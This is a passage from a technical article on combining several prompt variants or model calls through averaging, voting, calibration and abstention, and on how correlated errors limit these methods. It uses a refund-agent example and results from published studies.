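| 4 | Different worked example | 0.55 | Refund |
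| 5 | Answer by letter, with "refuse" as option A | 0.02 | Refuse |

In variant 5, the model strongly favours option A whatever the case. The average probability of "refund" is 0.474, so averaging denies the customer a refund. A majority vote grants it by four to one, and so does the median probability, 0.58. Averaging the logarithms of the probabilities makes the problem worse. After rescaling so that the two answers add up to 1, "refund" gets only 0.38, because a probability near zero has a large negative logarithm, which pulls the average down. If the developer had already dropped variant 5, the plain average would have been 0.59 and every rule would have granted the refund.

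Averaging can also be the better rule. Suppose three variants give "refund" probabilities of 0.45, 0.47 and 0.48, while two variants that present the delivery date more clearly give 0.92 and 0.95. A majority vote would result in a refusal by three to two, but the average is 0.65, which would result in a refund. Averaging works well when an extreme probability means that the prompt has brought out something relevant, but not when it means that the prompt is broken.

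Voronov and colleagues first tried voting but dropped it because it performed poorly on tasks with many classes. This could happen if, for example, five variants sort complaints into 14 categories, and each gives a probability of 0.35 to a different wrong category and 0.30 to the right one. The vote is then a five-way tie among wrong answers, but the right category easily has the highest average probability. For answers on a scale, such as star ratings, Niimi prefers the median to a vote because a vote treats one star and five stars as no further apart than four and five.

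When variants vote between two answers and their errors are independent, the best weight for a variant that is right with probability $p$ is $\ln(p/(1-p))$. A variant that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, and one that is right 60% of the time gets 0.4. Four of the weaker variants together have a weight of only 1.6, so adding them to the stronger one never changes the result. Estimating the weights takes labelled cases, and with few of them the weights will partly reflect luck.

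A developer can also pass all the answers to a model and have it choose one. This is useful for free text, such as five drafts of a message to the customer, which a program can't count as votes because no two are identical. The selecting model may also pick a minority answer because its reasoning is better. But this method adds a call, and the choice can depend on the wording of the selector's prompt and the order of the candidates, so the developer should shuffle the candidates and test the selector like any other prompt. Niimi discusses a financial system in which one model consolidated the decisions of several others, and objects that the extra layer makes the decision even harder to explain.

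Averaging needs the probability of each allowed answer, but some commercial APIs return only text. Voting still works with those APIs because it needs only the text of each answer.

### Evidence on averaging and voting

Voronov and colleagues introduced the name "template ensembles" for averaging over prompt formats. Jiang and colleagues had already averaged over prompts for factual questions, but they had to evaluate the prompts first, whereas template ensembles use formats drawn at random. Voronov and colleagues' 2024 study covered 21 models with 770 million to 70 billion weights on four classification tasks. On film reviews, with two worked examples in the prompt, Llama 2 70B averaged 83% accuracy with single formats (standard deviation 14 points) and 95% with ensembles of five formats (standard deviation one point). Falcon 40B rose from 79% to 93%, and Falcon 7B from 77% to 81%.

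Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025) got less favourable results in a later and larger comparison, *When Punctuation Matters*. They tested five methods of reducing sensitivity to format on eight open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, using 52 tasks and ten formats. Averaging significantly reduced the spread on four of the eight models, but it lowered accuracy. They attribute the loss to outliers, because a single poor format can skew the average, as variant 5 did in the refund example.

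The two findings conflict less than they appear to, because their baselines differ. Voronov and colleagues compared the ensemble with the mean accuracy of single formats, which a few terrible formats lower. Seleznyov and colleagues used the median, which such formats hardly affect. An ensemble can beat the mean of its members and still do worse than a typical member. Differences between the models and tasks probably matter too. For a developer who already has a decent prompt, the median is the more relevant comparison.

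Seleznyov and colleagues then tried majority voting on GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, two much larger models from spring 2025. To save money, they used only ten of the 52 tasks.

| Model | Method | Accuracy | Mean spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Single prompt | 62.4% | 3.2 points |
| GPT-4.1 | Majority vote | 62.5% | 1.8 points |
| DeepSeek V3 | Single prompt | 74.1% | 4.5 points |
| DeepSeek V3 | Majority vote | 74.2% | 2.8 points |

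Voting reduced the spread in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and task, and by at least 44% in nine of them. It did not make the models noticeably more accurate. The benefit of the extra calls is protection against having chosen a bad format by chance. This protection matters more on some tasks than the averages suggest, because a few tasks had spreads of eight to ten points before voting.

The larger models also had much less instability to remove. Among the smaller models, the mean spread on the same ten tasks was 16.1 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 19.0 for Qwen 2.5 7B. If sensitivity to format keeps falling as models improve, voting over formats will help less. But these tests changed only the format of classification and multiple-choice questions, and a model that ignores punctuation may still make errors when a policy is paraphrased. In the agent tests by Rabanser and colleagues, even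 recent models such as Gemini 3.5 Flash lost accuracy under paraphrase. A team using a current model should measure its sensitivity to both format and paraphrase, and skip the ensemble if sensitivity is low.

Seleznyov and colleagues also found that models were more sensitive to format when they wrote out their answer than when software compared the probabilities of the allowed answers. Where probabilities are available, comparing them requires no extra calls and may reduce this sensitivity before any voting.

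### Batch calibration

Some of the damage from a bad prompt is a constant bias towards one answer, and it is possible to correct this without writing any variants. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Batch Calibration*, take a batch of $B$ queries under a single prompt, compute the average score of each possible answer over the batch, and subtract it. In the version that Seleznyov and colleagues tested,

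$$b_y = \frac{1}{B} \sum_{i=1}^{B} \log P(y \mid x^{(i)}), \qquad \hat{y} = \arg\max_{y} \left[ \log P(y \mid x) - b_y \right]$$

where $b_y$ is the estimated bias towards answer $y$. It needs no labels and no additional model calls, whereas an ensemble of five needs five calls per query.

With two possible answers, the method amounts to subtracting the average log-odds from each request's log-odds, where the log-odds are the logarithm of the probability of "refund" divided by the probability of "refuse". Variant 5 gave the customer with the cracked kettle a refund probability of 0.02, or log-odds of −3.9. Suppose it gives every request very low odds, with average log-odds of −4.2 over a batch of 100 requests. Subtracting the average leaves this customer at +0.3, so she gets her refund. The method works here because the broken prompt still ranked her request above the average one.

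Earlier methods estimated the bias from an input with no meaningful content. One replaced the query with "N/A", which took one extra call, and another used strings of random words, which took 20. Zhou and colleagues found that this could introduce a new bias. In a task about whether a sentence answers a question, both were replaced with "N/A", and the model classified them as a match. On 13 classification tasks with one worked example, batch calibration had the best average result of the calibration methods they compared, for both the smallest and the largest of Google's PaLM 2 models.

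Batch calibration fails when one answer really is more common than the others, because subtracting the average removes any overall preference for that answer, even when that preference is correct. Suppose 90 of 100 requests deserve a refund, and the model gives "refund" a probability of 0.9 for each valid request and 0.1 for each invalid one. The average log-odds are 1.76. After subtraction, a request needs an original probability above 0.85 to be approved, instead of 0.5, so a later customer with a valid claim and a probability of 0.8 is refused. If only 50 of the 100 requests had been valid, the average would have been zero and the threshold would have stayed at 0.5.

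Seleznyov and colleagues found calibration too fragile under such imbalance and concluded that it needs a reliable estimate of how common each answer is. This is a serious limitation for an agent, because most customers who ask about a refund may be entitled to one, and that proportion can shift after a bad delivery of kettles. Zhou and colleagues offer an extension that fits one parameter of the correction to labelled cases, which might limit the harm if those cases have the same balance as live requests. They also describe a running average that a system can update as requests arrive, which suits an agent because it seldom receives requests in batches.

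Other remedies that Seleznyov and colleagues compared also have drawbacks. Sensitivity-aware decoding replaces random words in the input and penalises answers whose probability changes a lot, but it needs as many calls as an ensemble. Light fine-tuning on reformatted examples, which changes the model's weights, didn't make models more robust. A more recent paper, *Prompt-Robust Language Models* (2026), compares training strategies, but teams that use a model through an API usually have little control over its training.

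### Abstaining when the votes are split

A vote also shows how strongly the variants agree, and a system can use this to decide when not to answer. The developer sets a threshold $k$. If at least $k$ of the $N$ votes go to the leading answer, the system gives that answer, and otherwise it passes the case to a person. Nair-Kanneganti, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing LLM Response Trustworthiness Using Voting Ensembles*, judge such a system by three quantities. If $P(C)$ is the probability of giving a correct answer and $P(I)$ the probability of giving an incorrect one,

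$$\text{accuracy} = P(C), \qquad \text{yield} = P(C) + P(I), \qquad \text{trust} = \frac{P(C)}{P(C) + P(I)}$$

Yield is the share of cases that get an answer, and trust is the share of those answers that are right. Raising the threshold cannot increase accuracy or yield, since it only removes answers. It can still raise trust because it tends to remove more wrong answers than right ones.

With five variants, two possible answers and independent errors, and with each variant right 80% of the time, the figures are:

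| Votes required | Accuracy | Yield | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 94.2% | 100% | 94.2% |
| 4 of 5 | 73.7% | 74.4% | 99.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 32.8% | 32.8% | 99.9% |

Requiring four of the five votes to agree sends about a quarter of the cases to a person and cuts the error rate among the rest from 5.8% to 0.9%. Requiring all five to agree sends two thirds to a person and prevents few further errors.

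Real models make correlated errors, so their gains are smaller. Nair-Kanneganti and colleagues had 50 copies of Llama 3 70B answer arithmetic problems without showing any working. As the threshold rose, trust increased from 0.61 to 0.88 on multiplication and from 0.48 to 0.65 on expressions with several operations. Voting was no more accurate than a single copy in that test, but it did improve accuracy when the model could write out its reasoning.

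A test on clinical notes is closer to the work agents do. The smaller Llama 3 8B extracted three facts from each of 500 heart-surgery reports, and the team checked them against human-assigned labels.

| Fact extracted | Accuracy, single model | Accuracy, vote | Trust, lowest threshold | Trust, highest threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pumping strength of the left ventricle | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
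| Narrowing of the mitral valve | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Leakage of the mitral valve | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.93 |

For valve leakage, the share of given answers that were wrong fell from 30% to 7%, a far larger improvement than voting alone achieved. Nair-Kanneganti and colleagues call the accompanying loss of yield relatively modest, but whether it is acceptable depends on how many cases people have time to handle.

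Every vote in these experiments was a sample from the same prompt, so the method is a form of self-consistency with a threshold. The same rule works with prompt variants and may work better, because their agreement doesn't depend on a single wording.

The best threshold depends on how much a mistake costs. A shop might accept three votes out of five to refund £38 but require all five to refund £500. The developer should choose the thresholds on one set of labelled cases and measure how far the results can be trusted on another, because the threshold that looks best on a small set does so partly by chance.

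### Writing and weighting prompts automatically

*ELPO* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) automates the whole procedure, from writing the variants to weighting their votes. It generates prompts in three ways. First, a model studies cases that a prompt got wrong, works out why, and rewrites the prompt. Second, a model rephrases existing prompts or writes a new one after looking at the whole collection. Third, the method records the cases that the most prompts get wrong, and the model writes a prompt aimed at them. Each round produces 16 new prompts.

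Running every prompt on all the training data would take a lot of computation, so ELPO tests selectively. One search method fits a statistical model that predicts a prompt's score from its text, then tries the most promising prompts first. Another groups prompts with similar wording and divides its tests between groups that have scored well and groups it has hardly tried. In an example on one task, the search chose six prompts from a pool with an average F1 of 80.2, and four of them were among the pool's best five.

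The final ensemble combines high-scoring prompts from different clusters, so that they aren't all rewordings of one another. Zhang and colleagues choose the prompts' weights to maximise F1, with a penalty on large weights and a minimum weight for every prompt. They used GPT-4o to write the prompts and ByteDance's Doubao-pro to test the ensemble. The scores below are F1 for the first four tasks and accuracy for the other two.

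| Task | Best rival method | ELPO, no voting | ELPO, equal votes | ELPO, weighted votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIAR (false statements) | 60.3 | 63.3 | 66.7 | 72.1 |
| BBH-navigate (following directions) | 81.9 | 84.7 | 85.8 | 91.1 |
| ETHOS (hate speech) | 97.0 | 95.1 | 98.3 | 98.4 |
| ArSarcasm (sarcasm in Arabic) | 84.7 | 83.3 | 85.7 | 92.3 |
| WSC (resolving pronouns) | 84.0 | 91.2 | 94.7 | 95.9 |
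| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 91.7 | 93.3 | 93.8 | 96.0 |

Without voting, ELPO beat the best rival on four of the six tasks. Equal-weight voting added 0.5 to 3.5 points and put it ahead on all six. Weighting the votes added another 3.5 points on average, but the paper describes fitting the weights to the correct answers on what it calls the test dataset. If the scores come from the same data, the weighted results are too high, especially on BBH-navigate and WSC, which have only 97 and 123 test cases. Fitting a small ensemble's weights to chance patterns seems unlikely to explain the full 6.6-point gain on ArSarcasm, which has 2,110 test cases. The equal-vote results are still the safer guide to what a developer can expect.

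The comparison with competing methods is also slightly uneven. Methods such as ProTeGi and OPRO search for one good prompt, which needs only one call per query, while ELPO's ensemble needs several.

### What an ensemble costs

An ensemble of $N$ variants needs about $N$ times as many calls as a single prompt. If the refund prompt is 2,000 tokens long, five variants use 10,000 input tokens for each decision, plus five outputs. Providers' discounts for recently processed text can still apply if the customer's details come at the end of each prompt, because the text before them stays the same from one customer to the next. The calls can run at the same time, so the system waits only for the slowest and the delay needn't grow much. The team also has to write, check and test the variants, and repeat part of that work whenever the policy or the model changes.

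A majority vote of five can stop once three variants agree, because the remaining votes can't change the result. If the variants run one at a time, each is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a choice between two answers takes 3.6 calls on average. With variants that are right 95% of the time, it takes 3.2. The answer is the same as with all five votes, but the customer waits longer than if the variants ran in parallel.

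An agent saves more by using the ensemble only for some calls. Running all five variants for every call turns a 20-call run into 100 calls, and most of the original 20 are for steps like looking up an order, where a mistake does little harm and is easy to fix. If the shop uses the ensemble only for the decision to pay or refuse, the run takes 24 calls.

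## When the prompts agree on a wrong answer

Majority voting rests on an argument that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785. Suppose $N$ voters each choose between two answers, each is right with probability $p$, and an error by one voter makes an error by another no more likely. If $N$ is odd, the probability that the majority is right is

$$P_N = \sum_{k=(N+1)/2}^{N} \binom{N}{k} p^k (1-p)^{N-k}$$

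where each term is the probability that exactly $k$ votes are right. If $p$ is above one half, $P_N$ approaches 1 as $N$ grows. This is Condorcet's jury theorem. It has two conditions: each vote must be right more often than not, and errors must be independent.

Voting amplifies whichever answer the model already gives most often, even if that answer is wrong. If five votes are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 84% of the time, but if they are each right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time.

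A model can meet the first condition on average but fail it on many questions. Suppose half of a shop's refund requests are straightforward, and each vote on them is right 90% of the time. The other half depend on a clause that the model tends to misread, and each vote on those is right 30% of the time. A single prompt is right on 60% of requests overall. A majority vote of five is right on 99% of the straightforward requests but only 16% of the others, or about 58% overall.

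Voting nevertheless makes the answers more repeatable. Two attempts at the same request give the same answer 70% of the time with a single prompt and 86% with a vote of five, and outcome consistency rises from 0.40 to 0.71. A developer looking only at those numbers would think the ensemble was working. With a very large number of votes, the system would give the same answer to each request every time, and half of its answers would be wrong.

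*What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) reports this kind of gain in repeatability on a real labelling task. With GPT-4o mini, agreement between results rose from 0.71 with one prompt to nearly 0.9 with a vote over five rewordings, and to 0.95 with ten. The paper warns that voting doesn't necessarily make the labels more correct, because the model may have a systematic bias. If it does, the prompts can consistently agree on a wrong label.

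### More votes, lower accuracy

Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) found in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* that accuracy can rise and then fall as a system adds votes. They call a question easy if the right answer is the one the model gives most often, and hard if some wrong answer is more common. With more than two options, a question can be easy even if the model is right less than half the time, as long as its errors are spread across several wrong answers. As votes accumulate, the system gets nearly all the easy questions right and nearly all the hard ones wrong.

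They tested GPT-3.5 on multiple-choice questions from four datasets. One dataset, AVeriTeC, contained 500 claims to fact-check, with four possible verdicts. Accuracy on it rose and then fell as the number of calls increased from 2 to 1,000. For one hard claim, the model gave the right verdict 34% of the time and a particular wrong verdict 56% of the time, so a vote over many calls almost never gets it right.

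The mixture of questions determines whether accuracy rises at first. The table applies the binomial formula to the refund example and to a second mixture, which uses probabilities from a simulation by Chen and colleagues.

| Votes | Half at 0.9, half at 0.3 | Half at 0.85, half at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 62.5% |
| 3 | 59.4% | 64.6% |
| 5 | 57.7% | 64.5% |
| 7 | 56.2% | 63.9% |
| Very many | 50% | 50% |

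In the second mixture, the first extra votes correct many errors on the easy questions and add few on the hard ones, where the model is nearly as likely to be right as wrong. Once almost all the easy questions are answered correctly, further votes can only lower accuracy. In the first mixture, accuracy on the easy questions has little room to improve, so overall accuracy falls from the start.

GPT-3.5 is a very old model, but the arithmetic applies to any model whose most likely answer is wrong on some questions. A better model has this problem on fewer questions. Chen and colleagues also showed that you can predict the best number of votes from a small experiment. They fitted a curve to accuracy at six vote sizes, from 2 to 100 calls, and the curve closely matched accuracy at other sizes.

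### 719 hypotheses, ten times each

A study led from Washington State University shows how common stable errors can be. Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025), in *Unstable Intelligence*, took 719 hypotheses from 127 articles in marketing and management journals and asked ChatGPT whether each was true or false. They sent the identical prompt ten times per hypothesis and compared the answers with what the articles had found. In mid-2025, using GPT-5 mini, the results were:

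| Correct answers out of ten | Share of hypotheses |
|---|---|
| 10 | 72.9% |
| 4 to 9 | 9.2% |
| 1 to 3 | 4.0% |
| 0 | 13.9% |

ChatGPT got 72.9% of the hypotheses right every time and 13.9% wrong every time, so it was consistent on 86.8%, which is the paper's own figure for consistency. Press coverage has treated the 72.9% alone as the measure of consistency. SciTechDaily, for example, reported that ChatGPT gave consistent results in only about 73% of cases.

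When all ten answers to a hypothesis agreed, they were wrong about 16% of the time. A system that answered only in those cases would have been right 84% of the time, only slightly better than the 80% accuracy of single answers. A plain majority vote would also have gained little. Its accuracy could not have exceeded 82.1%, because it would have been wrong on the 17.9% of hypotheses with at most three correct answers.

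The model nearly always answered "true", so it was correct on only 16.4% of the hypotheses that the original research did not support. Its overall accuracy reached 80%, so these hypotheses can make up at most about 24% of the sample, and answering "true" every time would have scored at least 76%. The paper reports an accuracy of about 60% after adjusting for chance, but that adjustment assumes that guessing would be right half the time, which overstates the model's performance on such a lopsided sample.

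Cicek and colleagues acknowledge that published research can be wrong about which hypotheses are true. A study that finds no significant effect also hasn't shown that the effect doesn't exist. The pattern is still worrying for an agent. If the refund agent were as biased towards accepting customers' claims, it would repeatedly approve invalid requests, with every vote in favour of payment. Their study repeated one prompt, so it doesn't show whether different wordings would have reduced the bias.

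### How often models and prompts err alike

Most measurements of shared errors compare different models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second, compared with 33% and 13% if they had chosen at random among the wrong options.

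Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more on their errors. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. A team therefore can't assume that a second leading model from another company will make different mistakes.

The random baseline treats all wrong options as equally attractive, but exam questions often include an especially tempting one, which will explain some of the agreement. Such an option can win a majority vote whether or not the models have anything else in common. On questions about Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

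Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expresses this overlap as a number of effective votes. For each pair of voters with error rates $e_1$ and $e_2$, the correlation of their errors is

$$\phi = \frac{P(\text{both wrong}) - e_1 e_2}{\sqrt{e_1(1-e_1)\,e_2(1-e_2)}}$$

and if the average correlation over all pairs is $\bar{\phi}$, then $k$ voters have

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

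effective votes. Independent voters have $k$, and voters that always err together have one. Adding voters cannot push the number above $1/\bar{\phi}$. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the same limit in terms of variance. If each vote is right with probability $p$ and the correlation is $\rho$, the variance of the share of correct votes falls only to $p(1-p)\rho$, however many votes there are.

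Kohli had nine models from seven families judge whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs supported the second, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between models was 0.39, which made their nine votes worth 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. They agreed unanimously on 319 pairs and were wrong on 29 of those. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%, while simulated independent voters with the same error rates reached about 94%. On two similar datasets, the best single model beat the vote by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

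Some of these errors may be defensible readings, because the right answer was whatever most of 100 people chose, and the sample deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. Kohli attributes only 7% of the shortfall to differences in item difficulty, but measures difficulty by how much people disagreed. When an item is easy for people but hard for every model, the models' shared errors therefore count as correlation that difficulty doesn't explain.

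Differences in difficulty alone can produce correlations this large. In the refund example, votes on any one request are independent, but a wrong vote usually means the request is difficult. If one vote is wrong, a second is wrong 62.5% of the time, compared with 40% overall. The correlation is 0.375, so five votes count as two effective votes, but their majority is less accurate than a single vote. The number of effective votes measures only how much the voters overlap, so a developer still has to check whether voting improves accuracy.

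There is less evidence on several prompts to one model. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble*, gave eight models five prompts each and report that answers from one model under different prompts were typically more alike than answers from different models under one prompt. Their plot of results on competition maths questions shows that the five prompts to the same model were mostly right together or wrong together. They don't give a correlation between prompts that could be compared with Kohli's.

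### Attempts to reduce shared errors

The obvious remedy is to vary the prompts, which Nitarach (2026) tested in *Model Capability Dominates* on 50 olympiad-level maths problems, using eight votes from OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. With the same prompt for all eight votes, the system solved an average of 39.3 problems over 21 runs, with a standard deviation of 1.7. Three mixtures that gave some votes other strategies, such as starting with small cases or working backwards from the constraints, solved 40, 40 and 38 problems. Each mixture had only one run, so the results show no reliable gain or loss.

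One likely reason is that the new strategies were weaker. When all eight votes used the same alternative strategy, the system solved between 36 and 39 problems. Varying the prompts helps only if the vote gains more from having different errors than it loses from having more of them. Nitarach also argues that the errors were already uncorrelated, but the formula behind that claim gives $-1/(N-1)$ for every problem with a split vote, whatever the split, so it provides no evidence either way.

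These problems have numerical answers, so wrong attempts can scatter over many values and the right answer can win with a modest share of the votes. In a choice between refunding and refusing, all the wrong votes go to the same answer. Varying the prompts may matter more there, particularly if it changes how the model reaches the decision. One variant could first ask for the last day on which the customer may claim, then ask for a verdict, and another could ask for any grounds to refuse. This is reasonable to try, but Nitarach's results are a reason not to assume it works.

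The evidence for combining different models is better, though the results are mixed. Zhang, Lu and colleagues compared a majority vote over all 40 model-prompt combinations with the best single combination.

| Test | Best single combination | Majority of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition maths) | 50.4% | 62.7% |
| MMLU-Pro (expert knowledge) | 65.7% | 74.7% |
| CLadder (causal reasoning, yes or no) | 80.3% | 79.5% |

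The gain on AIME is probably larger than a team should expect elsewhere. The original problems have no answer options, so the researchers gave each one four wrong options, chosen at random from whole numbers up to 1,000. Few of these would draw votes from several models at once. On the yes-or-no questions, where all wrong votes go to the same answer, the vote was no better than the best single combination. The comparison is also between a vote that uses 40 calls and a single call.

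The paper's own proposal is to choose a small team whose members complement one another. A separate summariser model reads the team's answers and reasoning and gives the final answer. The selection method that did best overall builds the team one member at a time. In each round, it uses labelled questions to estimate how much an answer from each model would add to the current team, picks the model that would add most, and then picks that model's best prompt. It can pick a weak model if that model is right where the others are wrong.

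With five answers each, a complementary team scored 81.2% on CLadder and 73.8% on MMLU-Pro, while five prompts to the single most accurate model scored 78.6% and 72.2%. On AIME the scores were 65.4% and 34.9%, but the best model alone scored about 50%, so much of the gap arose because the summariser made good answers worse. Choosing a team this way took 400 labelled questions and 16,000 calls to the summariser. For gains of two or three points, many developers will prefer to pay for a better model. In Nitarach's tests, switching from gpt-oss-20b to gpt-oss-120b, with eight votes each, raised the average from 31.0 to 39.3 problems.

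An external checker can reject an answer regardless of how many votes it has. In the refund case, a short program can subtract the delivery date from the complaint date and block any refund after 30 days. Even if all five variants count from the order date, the program will still count from delivery. It can check only conditions that someone can write as rules, so it can't judge whether a photograph shows a cracked kettle.

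Such checkers have clear room to improve on voting, at least in mathematics. Nitarach cites an analysis by the competition's hosts in which at least one of 20 attempts by gpt-oss-120b was right on about 45.5 of 50 problems. Voting solved 39.3 on average, so some right answers were evidently losing the vote. Nitarach suggests using a verifier to select them but doesn't test one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* similarly reports that at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions. This is weaker evidence because, if the questions had four options, at least one of 15 random guessers would be right 98.7% of the time.

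Using another language model as the checker brings back the problem of shared errors. Kim and colleagues used models to grade the answers of other models and found that each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. The effect was especially strong for models from the same company. Chen and colleagues also tested a system in which a model filtered out answers it judged wrong before the vote, and found that more calls could still lower the system's accuracy.

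### Finding shared errors in labelled data

A developer can't find shared errors by looking for disagreement, because the prompts agree. A unanimous mistake would get a perfect score of 0 on the sensitivity measure that Errica and colleagues proposed for unlabelled requests. To find these errors, the developer needs test cases with known answers.

Suppose a developer runs five prompt variants on 200 labelled refund requests, and each variant gets 40 of them wrong. The developer first counts how many variants got each request wrong and compares these counts with the binomial prediction for independent errors. The observed counts in this example are invented.

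| Variants wrong | Requests expected if independent | Requests observed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66 | 133 |
| 1 | 82 | 16 |
| 2 | 41 | 16 |
| 3 | 10 | 6 |
| 4 | 1 | 11 |
| 5 | 0 | 18 |

The majority vote is wrong on 35 of the 200 requests, compared with 40 for a single variant and about 12 if errors were independent. On average, two variants are both wrong on 28 requests, so their errors have a correlation of 0.625 and the five variants amount to 1.4 effective votes. Unanimous answers are right 88% of the time, compared with 99.9% with independent errors. A shop that assumed independence and automatically paid large refunds whenever all five variants agreed would be taking a much bigger risk than it thought.

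Next, the developer should calculate the effective votes for the usual baseline, five samples of one prompt. If the baseline also has about 1.4 effective votes, rewording the prompt has not made the errors less correlated. If it has 1.1, rewording has helped a little. Few published studies make this comparison, though it takes only 1,000 calls.

For questions with several options, it also matters whether the wrong answers match. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures this for pairs of models. It takes five samples from each model on every question and counts how many of the 25 pairings contain the same wrong answer. It then subtracts the matches expected from the two models' error rates and from how attractive each wrong option is, and divides by the largest possible excess. A developer could apply the same calculation to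 two prompts.

The last step is to read the 18 requests that every variant got wrong. Some may have the wrong label, since a mistake in the answer key looks like an error that all the variants share. Others may depend on a sentence in the policy that people also read in two ways, in which case the shop should rewrite the sentence. The rest may have something in common, such as a delivery date several days away from the order date. Kohli found such a pattern. When all nine models were wrong, 51% of the mistakes were answers of "contradiction", although that was the right label for only 16.5% of the items. The developer can use a pattern like this to decide what to correct in the prompt or check with a program, and then test the correction on a fresh set of labelled requests.

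## Voting on an agent's actions

An agent can fail most long tasks even if it rarely makes a mistake. If it has a 1% chance of error at each step and any error ruins the task, it completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time ($0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$).

Voting at each step can greatly raise the agent's completion rate. If the software samples three proposals for every step and follows the majority, and each proposal has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, a step goes wrong only when at least two of the three are wrong. The chance of that is $3(0.01)^2(0.99) + (0.01)^3$, or about 0.0003, so the agent completes all 100 steps 97% of the time.

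Shared errors cancel much of the gain from voting. Suppose 30% of errors are shared, so that all three proposals make the same mistake on 0.3% of steps and each errs independently on another 0.7%. The chance of a wrong step is then about 0.00315, and success falls to 73%. Adding votes hardly helps, because removing every independent error would raise success only to $0.997^{100}$, or 74%.

| Votes per step | All errors independent | 30% of errors shared |
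|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 37% |
| 3 | 97% | 73% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 74% |

In real tasks, an agent that opens the wrong page can usually go back, but the mistake stays in its context and makes later mistakes more likely.

### Three places to vote

The simplest method is to run the agent on the whole task several times and take a vote among the final answers. This works when the task ends in a short answer, such as a name or a number. A refund task ends in a changed database instead. If each run has its own copy of the database, a program can compare the copies afterwards and choose the most common end state. This comparison misses errors in the process, such as issuing the refund before the customer has agreed.

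Alternatively, the software can hold a vote on each action. At each step, it samples several proposals from the same context and carries out the winning one. A third option is to finish several runs and have a model or program choose the best one, which doesn't require any two runs to match.

| Where the choice happens | What must be comparable | Calls for a 20-call run with five candidates | Who acts |
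|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | Answers or end states | 100 | All five runs |
| Next action | Proposals for one step | 100, plus any calls to group them | Only the winning proposal |
| Whole trajectory | Accounts of what each run did | 100, plus calls to describe and compare runs | All five runs |

The last column matters most for the refund agent. If five runs act on the live system, the customer with the cracked kettle could receive five payments of £38, £190 in total, and five messages asking her to confirm. The runs therefore need a simulated copy of the shop. The database is easy to copy, but the customer's replies have to be simulated, and the simulation may say something she wouldn't.

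After choosing a run, the software still has to issue the actual refund. The order may have changed in the meantime, perhaps because a staff member has already refunded it, so a program should check the live record just before paying.

Voting before execution avoids most of this, because the five proposals are only text until the software acts on one of them. Making the refund tool reject a second refund for the same order is also sensible, though it wouldn't stop five live runs from sending five messages.

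The drawback of voting on each action is that all the proposals start from the same context. If the agent wrote earlier that the kettle arrived 39 days ago, all five proposals will probably favour a refusal. Separate runs would each read the delivery date independently.

### Acceptable actions that don't match

Suppose the agent has looked up the order and must now ask the customer to confirm the refund. Three of its five proposals are confirmation requests, each worded differently, and the other two are identical calls to the refund tool. A vote that counts exact matches gives the refund call two votes and each request one, so the agent issues the refund without her confirmation, even though most of the proposals were right.

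Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2024) identified this problem in an early study of voting on actions, *Soft Self-Consistency Improves Language Model Agents*. They point out that the commands `ls -ltr` and `ls -trl` list files in the same way but don't match as text. When they sampled five commands per request, no command won a majority for 86% of requests.

Their solution was to stop counting votes and score each proposal by the probabilities the model gave its tokens. For an action $y$ made up of tokens $y_1, \ldots, y_n$, and a context $x$,

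$$\text{score}(y) = f\big(P(y_1 \mid x),\ P(y_2 \mid y_1, x),\ \ldots,\ P(y_n \mid y_1, \ldots, y_{n-1}, x)\big)$$

and the agent takes the action with the highest score. The function $f$ was the mean for two of their tasks and the minimum for the third, depending on which worked better on separate development data. The choice can change the winner. An action with token probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 has a mean of 0.80 and a minimum of 0.7, while one with 0.99, 0.99 and 0.5 has a mean of 0.83 and a minimum of 0.5.

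They tested the method with CodeLlama-34B, a 2023 model, on writing Bash commands, shopping on a simulated site (WebShop) and doing chores in a text game (ALFWorld).

| Task | Single action, no sampling | Exact-match vote of 10 | Soft Self-Consistency, 10 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bash | 27.1% | 28.7% | 30.0% |
| WebShop | 16.0% | 18.0% | 24.6% |
| ALFWorld | 18.7% | 20.5% | 25.2% |

These results are now mainly of historical interest because the model is long out of date and the gains were small relative to the noise. The standard deviation across three repetitions was between two and six points for the two sampling methods, and the 6.6-point gain over voting on WebShop amounts to about three of its 50 shopping requests. However, the problem with exact matching applies to any model.

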